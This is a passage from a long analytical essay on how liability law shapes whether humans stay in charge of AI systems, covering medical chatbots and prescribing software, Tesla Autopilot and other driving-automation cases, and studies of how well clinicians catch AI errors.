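In its earlier terms, Doctronic (2024) described its service as "frequently incorrect", told users to discuss everything with their real doctor, and barred people without a primary care physician from using it. Each user's own doctor was supposed to act as an intermediary, although the company had no obvious way to ensure this. Once Utah allowed the AI to renew prescriptions, Doctronic could no longer rely on that doctor. It turned to liability limits and insurance instead, which suggests that a vendor can reduce its liability without keeping a clinician in the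 decision.

The FDA's role is uncertain. Doctronic's software could not easily qualify for the decision-support exemption, because the exemption covers recommendations to professionals, and the software deals with patients. The company's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission. According to the newspaper, they regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. If a court agreed, an injured patient might have to show that the AI fell below a standard of care instead of proving a product defect.

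In October 2026 Utah went further and authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. Doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Because the state requires this advisory design, the doctor's presence doesn't show what the vendor would have chosen under tort law alone.

### Chatbots without disclaimers

The learned intermediary doctrine should not protect the vendor when people ask a general-purpose chatbot about their health, because no clinician reviews the answer. If vendors design their products mainly to avoid liability, these chatbots should be the most cautious medical AI products. They should refuse difficult questions, refer people to doctors and often remind them that a chatbot is not a doctor.

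The reminders have nearly disappeared. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive models from several companies on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. It counted how many answers included a medical disclaimer, such as a statement that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to just under 1 percent in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025 for the images, which included mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin.

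A disclaimer is one of the easiest precautions a vendor can take. It requires no clinician and no change to what the system can do, and it might help the vendor argue that it warned the user. If companies were very worried about lawsuits over medical advice, they would have had little reason to drop it. The main drawback is commercial, since users annoyed by repeated warnings may choose a chatbot without them.

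Companies have kept stronger language in their policies. In October 2025 OpenAI updated its usage policies to prohibit "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and ask about test results. OpenAI says the product supports medical care without replacing it and is not for diagnosis or treatment. At launch, the company said more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health.

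A warning in a policy document protects users less than one in the answer they are reading. If the vendor knew that hardly anyone read the policy document, a patient could argue that the warning in it was inadequate, as with Sterling Drug's product cards.

There is also some evidence that ChatGPT Health is not cautious enough about emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026, *Nature Medicine*) gave it test cases with a known level of urgency. In about half of the cases that needed emergency care, it recommended less urgent care. Advice to go to hospital would have protected the patient and probably the company too, so fear of liability does not seem to have made the product consistently cautious.

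Companies facing the same law have also made different choices. When Anthropic introduced its health features in January 2026, it said it had designed its chatbot, Claude, to add disclaimers where relevant, acknowledge uncertainty and direct users to healthcare professionals. Tort law alone cannot explain differences like this, which could come from a company's safety policy, its customers or its view of the legal risk.

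### Can the hypothesis explain the chatbots?

One possible explanation is that chatbot companies expect to pay very little. An injured person has to prove what the chatbot said, that they followed its advice and that different advice would have prevented the injury. They also face the unsettled arguments about free speech and whether software is a product. The wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies may change that expectation, but they mostly concern emotional dependence and self-harm, and a company could regard ordinary medical mistakes as a smaller risk.

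Another explanation is that the patient takes the clinician's place. A chatbot that tells someone to stop taking a drug is still an advisory system, because that person makes the decision. The company can argue that they should have asked a doctor. In many states, a person who bears more than half of the fault for their own injury recovers nothing. If a jury in such a state assigned 60 percent of the fault for a $500,000 injury to the patient and 40 percent to the company, the company would pay nothing. If the 60 percent had fallen on a doctor instead, the company would owe the patient at least $200,000.

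On this view, vendors need only someone else to make the final decision, not necessarily a learned intermediary, and patients may be even more useful to them than doctors. That could explain why chatbots give advice freely but usually leave the user to act on it. It does not explain the missing disclaimers, which would have helped vendors argue that the patient should have known better.

Better accuracy may be part of the reason. Sharma and colleagues found that disclaimers became less common as models got better at interpreting medical images. A company whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes expects fewer injuries and has less need to warn people. But disclaimers fell by more than 95 percent over three years, and even a much better chatbot makes some mistakes, so commercial pressure probably mattered too.

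Doctors could still share the liability for a chatbot's advice. Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law may come to require clinicians to ask patients whether AI has given them prescribing advice. A doctor could then be negligent for failing to ask and so missing that a patient had started a dangerous combination of drugs on a chatbot's advice. The chatbot's vendor could blame the doctor even though it had not designed its product to involve one.

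## What does driving automation show about liability and design?

A chatbot company can blame the user who followed its advice, and a carmaker can often blame the driver. Cars are a better test of whether being able to blame the user affects design, because companies have put both supervised and unsupervised driving systems on public roads, and juries, prosecutors and regulators have responded to deaths involving these systems.

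### Who must watch the road?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A human driver has to watch the road the whole time up to Level 2, but from Level 3 upwards nobody has to watch while the system is driving. Most of the argument about liability concerns the three levels in the table.

| Level | Who must watch the road? | Likeliest target for blame after a crash | Example |
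|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, at all times | The driver | Tesla Autopilot |
| 3 | Nobody while the system drives, but the driver must take over when asked | The maker, or a driver who ignored the request | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Nobody, within the area and conditions the system can handle | The company running the car | Waymo robotaxis |

A Level 2 car steers and brakes without waiting for approval, although a person remains in charge, as in an advisory design. It is closer to software that goes ahead unless someone objects, and the driver may have only a second or two to object. The maker can therefore blame the driver even though the system doesn't require the driver to make each decision.

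### The Key Largo crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a rural two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes the crash that followed. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for such roads and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not warn him or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides died, and Angulo was severely injured.

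McGee admitted that watching the road was his job, and Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had built a system that encouraged drivers to stop watching. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that they said the car should have had:

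- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road;
- a camera to check that he was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Tesla had warned drivers in its manual to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads. The software let McGee use it elsewhere, so the restriction was only a warning.

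Tesla also had records of McGee's inattention. He had 23 "strikeouts" in three months, each cutting off Autopilot because he was not attentive enough. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of it. Wyeth was in a similar position with its polio vaccine because it had reason to know that clinics were not making the individual decisions Wyeth relied on.

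Bloom let the main claims go to trial. She reasoned that an injury can have several legal causes, so McGee's carelessness did not rule out Tesla's liability. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn about the obvious danger of driving without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was trusting Autopilot to avoid a crash, and that this danger might not be obvious to people who had heard Tesla's claims about the system. One Tesla commercial stated, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, but the test was what an ordinary consumer would understand.

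That commercial comes close to stating the hypothesis that companies keep a person in charge to satisfy the law, but "legal reasons" could just as easily refer to traffic laws that require a driver as to lawsuits.

### The verdict and what followed

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Compensation totaled about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant.

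Tesla owed about $86 million less in compensation because the driver shared the blame. But it also owed all of the punitive damages, which were more than twice what it saved. A company that is only partly to blame for a crash can therefore still pay more than the victims' entire losses if a jury decides that the company's own conduct deserves punishment.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher then recovered it. On February 20, 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

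Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to $170 million.

In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the verdict will make products less safe. It says the jury punished Tesla for offering one new safety technology without adding several others, so a cautious company would offer none. It also points out that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary hazards and cause a rear-end crash. These concerns are reasonable for the braking claim but weaker for the other two features. The Chamber says those features were not widely available in 2019, but General Motors had been selling them since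 2017 in Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that works only on mapped highways and uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. Super Cruise also shows that two companies facing the same tort law can design driver supervision very differently.

### When the driver is the victim

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, but most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, according to Marquette Law School. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would recover nothing, and the same goes for a chatbot user who was mostly to blame for their own injury. The driver's legal responsibility therefore protects the maker best when the driver is the one hurt.

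Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. It has settled many other such cases. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a confidential settlement over a February 2023 crash in California. A Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck at about 70 mph, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and badly injuring his brother. In 2025 the judge had allowed a claim that Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Blaming the driver is a weaker defense against this kind of claim, because the driver's misplaced trust is part of the complaint.

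### The Uber test car in Tempe

A supervisor can also face criminal charges. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a self-driving car, but during testing it relied on an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and intervene.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Vasquez was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

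Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. When it resumed tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored them in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It made these changes after a federal investigation, the loss of permission to test in Arizona and worldwide publicity, but no verdict forced it to make them.

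### How people divide the blame

The Key Largo verdict resembles the results of earlier experiments. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine.

In a study by Awad and colleagues, when only the driver or only the car made a mistake, participants mostly blamed whichever one had made it. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the car less than the driver. Both make mistakes in a typical Level 2 crash, because the system fails to respond to a hazard and the driver fails to correct it. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on carmakers to fix faulty software, and suggested that national safety rules might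 be necessary.

Later research is mixed. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022) found that participants mainly blamed the driver even when they recognised that automation had made the crash harder to avoid. But *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found that participants tended to blame the automation and its creators more than the human user. Like the mock jurors in the radiologist studies, none of these participants heard days of evidence. The Key Largo jurors did, and they still assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla. Their punitive award shows that jurors can blame the driver more and still punish the company heavily.

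### Mercedes and the promise to take responsibility

Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, let drivers look away from the road in slow traffic on certain highways. In the United States, it worked at up to 40 mph on parts of the freeway network in California and Nevada, but not at night or in rain. If it reached its limits, the driver had about ten seconds to take over.

In 2022 Mercedes representatives told Road & Track that drivers would not be legally liable for the car's operation while Drive Pilot was on. Many people took this as a promise to pay for any crash. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2023 that Mercedes had accepted liability only for defects in its product, which product liability law already required, and that a driver who neglected their remaining duties could still be liable. Whether a driver has neglected those duties can be disputed.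 German law, for example, requires the driver to take over when the car asks or when obvious circumstances make it necessary, but a driver watching a film may not notice those circumstances.

Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot in January 2026, a little over two years after introducing it in the United States. WardsAuto reports that the company's updated flagship, the S-Class, instead has a "Level 2++" system, which requires the driver to supervise. Drivers can do more with the new system than with Drive Pilot but have to accept more responsibility for it.

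### Cars without a driver

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Anyone a robotaxi injures can claim against Waymo and its insurers, though another motorist may share the fault. Waymo employs remote staff who give the car guidance when it requests help, for example about a blocked road, but the car can reject their suggestions. This reverses the usual advisory design, in which the machine advises and a human decides.

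In a 2024 paper, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied the claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. They counted two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. More recent analyses by Waymo itself, based on crashes instead of claims, have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

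In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company paused driverless rides nationwide. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software.

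A robotaxi company accepts more liability than a company that keeps human drivers, but it saves the drivers' wages, much as the autonomous CT software saves radiologists' time. Waymo's low injury rate makes that trade more attractive. Regulators can be a more immediate threat to a robotaxi company than lawsuits. Cruise lost its permits within weeks of the crash, long before a lawsuit could have reached a verdict.

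### Did carmakers choose Level 2 to avoid blame?

S&P Global (2026) attributes the shift from Level 3 to more advanced Level 2 systems mainly to liability, development costs and regulation. Carmakers have emphasised cost. A Mercedes spokesperson said Drive Pilot was expensive to develop and offered customers a narrow benefit, according to Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops 'Eyes‑Off' From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites changes among Mercedes' suppliers. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its Level 3 program in 2025, citing cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited consumer interest.

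Companies may prefer not to mention liability, so these statements are weak evidence that it did not matter. A rough calculation is more useful. Drive Pilot cost American customers $2,500 a year. Suppose an owner used it for 2,000 miles a year and it led to about one injury claim per million miles, the rate for human driving in the Swiss Re comparison. At an invented average of $50,000 per claim, Mercedes would expect to pay about $100 a year for that car, or 4 percent of the price. But a single award as large as the one against Tesla would equal a year's fees from 97,000 customers. Fear of a rare, very large verdict could therefore discourage a company even if its expected losses were small.

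Mercedes is still working on unsupervised driving. WardsAuto reports that it is developing a new Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi. Liability was probably not its main objection, since it is developing a faster system even though crashes at 81 mph do far more damage than crashes at 40. A faster system would be much more useful to customers, which fits the company's explanation.

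Regulation also favours Level 2. California requires a permit for cars that drive themselves, but not for driver assistance. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2020 that its system for city streets was Level 2, which exempted it from the permit requirement. Similarly, a vendor of decision support can avoid FDA regulation by leaving the decision to a doctor. In both cases, keeping a person in charge reduces both regulation and liability, so it is hard to tell which benefit mattered more.

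### What changed after verdicts and rulings

Design changes made soon after a legal decision are better evidence of its effect than later changes. If liability strongly influences design, Tesla would be expected to have restricted Autopilot or improved its driver monitoring soon after the 2025 verdict.

Much of the relevant change came earlier, from regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla issued a recall that added warnings and made it easier for drivers to lose access to Autopilot. A plaintiffs' expert in the Key Largo case testified that this update would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from using Autopilot that day. But Tesla still did not limit Autopilot to suitable roads,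 and NHTSA opened a new investigation after counting 20 crashes in updated cars.

Tesla has also changed its product names mainly in response to regulators. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* says the agency accused Tesla of false advertising in November 2023, and the company later replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". After a judge heard the case, the DMV gave Tesla 60 days to fix the remaining problem or face a suspension. Carscoops' *Tesla Avoids A Massive California Ban By Junking Its Most Famous Feature* reports that Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

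In October 2026, Tesla renamed its system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) links the change to Tesla's efforts to get the system approved there. Tesla kept the American name, which suggests that the verdict was not the main reason for the change, since the jury that punished Tesla was in the United States.

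After the verdict, Tesla did not obviously make its supervision stricter. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said on X that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most states ban texting while driving, so a driver who texted could get a ticket and would be easy to blame after a crash.

Tesla's clearest response to lawsuits has been to settle them. 凤凰网 reports that it settled more pending cases after Bloom upheld the verdict, including one in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March 2026. Electrek notes that the arguments for the bill overlapped with those later made for Tesla on appeal, and that a lobbying firm has recently begun representing Tesla on this kind of liability. A company facing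 large verdicts may find it cheaper to get the law changed than to change its product.

So far, the threat of losing access to a market has produced more visible changes than a $243 million award. This evidence is limited because Tesla is one company, its appeal is unfinished, and it may have changed its software without announcing why. Lawsuits can also affect design before any verdict. Tesla began using a cabin camera to monitor drivers in some models in May 2021, a month after Benavides's family sued, but regulators were also pressing it to improve monitoring.

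### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

British law addresses the person who is formally in charge of a vehicle but not driving it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car fails this test because its driver must keep watching.

If the government authorises a car to drive itself, a company called the authorised self-driving entity becomes responsible for how it behaves. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for that, and regulators can take action against the company instead. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. They must also take over when the car properly requests it, and they lose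 the immunity if they do not respond in time.

People injured by a self-driving car would not have to prove who was at fault. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer generally pays them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Victims therefore avoid the expense of searching for a software defect, which makes claims against AI vendors so difficult.

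The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. A company must either seek authorisation and accept responsibility, or tell customers that they are driving. But a carmaker can still sell a very capable Level 2 system and leave the driver liable, so the Act does not remove the incentive to keep a nominal human supervisor.

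The Act became law in May 2024, but its main provisions depend on detailed regulations, and the government aims to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, the government announced that it would bring forward small pilots of taxi and bus-like services without safety drivers to spring 2026.

### How medicine differs

Drivers are consumers, so Tesla must warn them directly rather than through a trained intermediary. McGee learned about Autopilot from information in the car and probably from online videos. A radiologist has years of training in reading scans and works for a hospital that can test the software first. Courts may therefore expect a radiologist to understand a technical warning that would be inadequate for a driver.

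Drivers are also less worth suing than doctors. Florida does not require most drivers to carry insurance for injuries they cause to others, so a badly hurt victim may have to sue the carmaker. A patient can usually collect from a doctor's malpractice insurer or from the hospital. A radiologist's liability may therefore protect a CT software vendor better than a driver's liability protects Tesla.

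Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who never chose to use Autopilot and did nothing that Tesla could use to reduce their claims. Patients also rarely choose the software that reads their scans and are seldom at fault for its mistakes. Unlike the bystanders, they usually agreed to the treatment, and a doctor may have explained its risks. A vendor might cite that consent in its defense, but it could not argue that the patient should have been watching the software.

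## Does the person kept in charge catch the machine's errors?

A patient cannot check the software that reads their brain scan, so when the software only advises, the radiologist has to protect them from its mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that a person might fairly be held responsible for a decision if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. The radiologist therefore needs the freedom to reject the software's result, access to the scan itself, the skill to read it and a few minutes to do so. The mistake must also be one that a person can recognise, and if any of these conditions is missing, the radiologist supervises the software in name only.

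### Clinicians and AI, separately and together

Most trials of medical AI compare clinicians who use it with clinicians who don't, which shows whether the AI helps the clinician. Researchers also have to test the AI alone to find out whether adding a clinician improves the results.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main trials. The largest, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.0 in the standard group, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower with AI. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). This is strong evidence for AI-supported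 screening, but the trial cannot show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, because it did not test the software without them.

Two trials of diagnosis from written cases included a test of the AI by itself. In one, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians either ordinary reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Access to the model made almost no difference to the physicians' scores, although the model scored far higher by itself.

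Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix this with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the physician's and listed where they disagreed. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's answer first and 43 gave their own answer first. Both groups scored higher than physicians alone, whose score came from the second group's initial answers. Neither group scored higher than the AI alone, though the differences were not statistically significant.

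| Task and measure | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening: share of cancers detected (MASAI) | 73.8% | 80.5% | Not tested |
| Written cases: median score (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Written cases: average score (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% (90% in the abstract) |

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI to begin with. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. If medicine follows the same pattern, a doctor's approval will add less accuracy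 as the models improve, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.

Tests on written cases overstate the AI's ability, however, because a doctor has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on who did the scanning. The software needed a skilled person to produce the image, which is a different job from approving the result.

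### When the advice is wrong

An average score can hide poor supervision, because the AI usually gives good advice and the supervisor matters most when it doesn't. So some researchers have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice.

In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Part of each gap may reflect help from the right suggestions as well as harm from the wrong ones.

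A smaller British study measured the harm more directly by having ten breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71 percent alone but only 39 percent with the AI. The absence of a flag apparently reassured them. If radiologists behave the same way with brain scans, advisory software could cause a missed bleed even when a qualified person reads every image.

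Both experiments contained far more errors than clinicians would meet in practice, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so they do not show how often supervision fails in a hospital. Clinicians there might be more careful, but they might also be less suspicious if the software has been right for weeks.

Doctors defer to human experts as well as to machines. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount. Replacing the software with a senior colleague would therefore not remove the problem if the physician saw the colleague's answer first.

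### What supervisors often lack

Checking AI advice takes time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Help from GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about 119 seconds per case. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 20 patients a day would need about 40 more minutes, which a clinic that bought AI to save time may not provide.

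To catch the AI's errors, the clinician also needs information that does not come from the AI. A radiologist can look at the scan, but a doctor reading an AI's summary of a 500-page record would have to read the record to know what the summary left out. People defer more as an answer becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

A doctor's skill is usually the strongest reason for putting them in charge, but regular use of AI may weaken that skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. Sánchez treats this as only an early warning,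 because the patients may have differed between the two periods and nobody knows whether the decline lasted. Teaching doctors about AI may not protect them from its errors. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received no wrong advice.

A doctor with the skill to catch a program's errors may not feel free to act on it. Crootof and colleagues describe NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its developer insists that the score does not replace a doctor's judgment. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, so doctors have little practical freedom to overrule the program.

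Some errors can't be detected from a single case. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor might notice the false alerts but gets no alert for a patient the model misses, and only someone comparing thousands of records could discover how often the model missed sepsis.

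### Why people end up in the loop anyway

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when such supervision fails, blaming an operator who had little control protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and misleading readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the designers had not given them the information they needed, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

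Blaming the human operator can protect a company at first but fail once investigators obtain its records. After two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, Boeing first pointed to the pilots. Investigators then found a flaw in the flight-control software and learned that Boeing had misled regulators about it, which left gaps in the pilots' training. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge.

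Crootof and colleagues focus more on how lawmakers put people in this position. Lawmakers see that machines are rigid and people are flexible, so they add a person and expect the strengths of both. The combined system can just as easily be as slow as a person and as rigid as a machine. Liability rules that reward a company for having someone to blame add to the problem.

Lawmakers also rarely specify the person's job. Crootof and colleagues list nine possibilities, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, explaining decisions, treating people with dignity, slowing the process down and accepting responsibility. These jobs need different arrangements. For example, a doctor needs time with the patient to explain a result and time with the scan to check it. European data protection law at least distinguishes real from token involvement. Under regulators' guidance on its rules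 for "solely" automated decisions, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

Price applies this argument to doctors in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*. In an interview with Michigan Law, he said clinicians "often aren't great at catching AI errors", and the places that need AI most may have no suitable clinician. The autonomous test for diabetic eye disease avoids this shortage by working without a specialist.

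He wants hospitals to define the clinician's task, train them for it and monitor how well the clinician and the AI perform together. In the longer term, according to The Regulatory Review, he wants developers to test medical AI with minimal supervision and experts to audit random samples of its work. The audit of the Epic model supports his proposal, because it found what individual doctors could not. But an audit finds a pattern of errors after some patients have been harmed, whereas a radiologist can sometimes catch a bleed the AI missed before the patient goes home.

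### The case for a person who answers

People who must answer for their mistakes have a reason to stay alert. In an older experiment with a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among volunteers who expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment faced no such pressure, so their results may exaggerate how readily a doctor who treats real patients and could lose a licence would follow bad advice.

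But fear of blame doesn't give clinicians more time or information, and it can lead to defensive medicine instead of better judgment. The Polish endoscopists were responsible for the results of real patients' care, yet they found fewer adenomas. Accountability should help most when clinicians can check the answer but might not bother, as with a radiologist who has the scan open and ten minutes to spare.

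Keeping a doctor in charge also benefits patients in ways that accuracy figures don't measure. Patients can ask the doctor why they need an operation, object to the answer, and complain to a licensing board if the doctor was careless. Crootof and colleagues take these benefits seriously but warn that a doctor who doesn't know how the AI reached its result may invent a justification. They also note that some people consider it disrespectful for a machine alone to make an important decision about someone. A hospital could address that concern by having a doctor discuss the result with the patient, even if the doctor couldn't make the result more accurate.

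Patients can question the AI's role only if they know about it. Mello, Char and Xu proposed in *JAMA* in 2025 that hospitals need not tell patients about some AI tools if the risk is low after accounting for how likely clinicians are to catch errors. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* objects that the proposal relies on human review while admitting that automation bias and heavy workloads weaken that review. A hospital that overestimated how well its clinicians catch errors could leave patients unaware of a tool that isn't being checked effectively.

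### Making supervision real

A widely recommended safeguard is to hide the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded their own, but the trial evidence for it is mixed. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between physicians who saw the AI's answer first and those who answered first, and the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the AI in that trial was usually right, so copying it helped. A fair test of supervision would compare the two orders on cases where the AI is wrong. When the AI received the physician's answer along with the case, its supposedly independent opinion also seemed to lean towards that answer, so the software should produce its own answer before it receives the clinician's.

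Tort law gives the radiologist some reason to read first, since mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who did. The vendor's incentive is less clear. If the extra reading led a jury to shift 20 percentage points of fault from the radiologist to the vendor, the vendor would pay $200,000 more of a $1 million award under several liability. It would gain from this design only if the extra reading prevented enough injuries to offset that cost.

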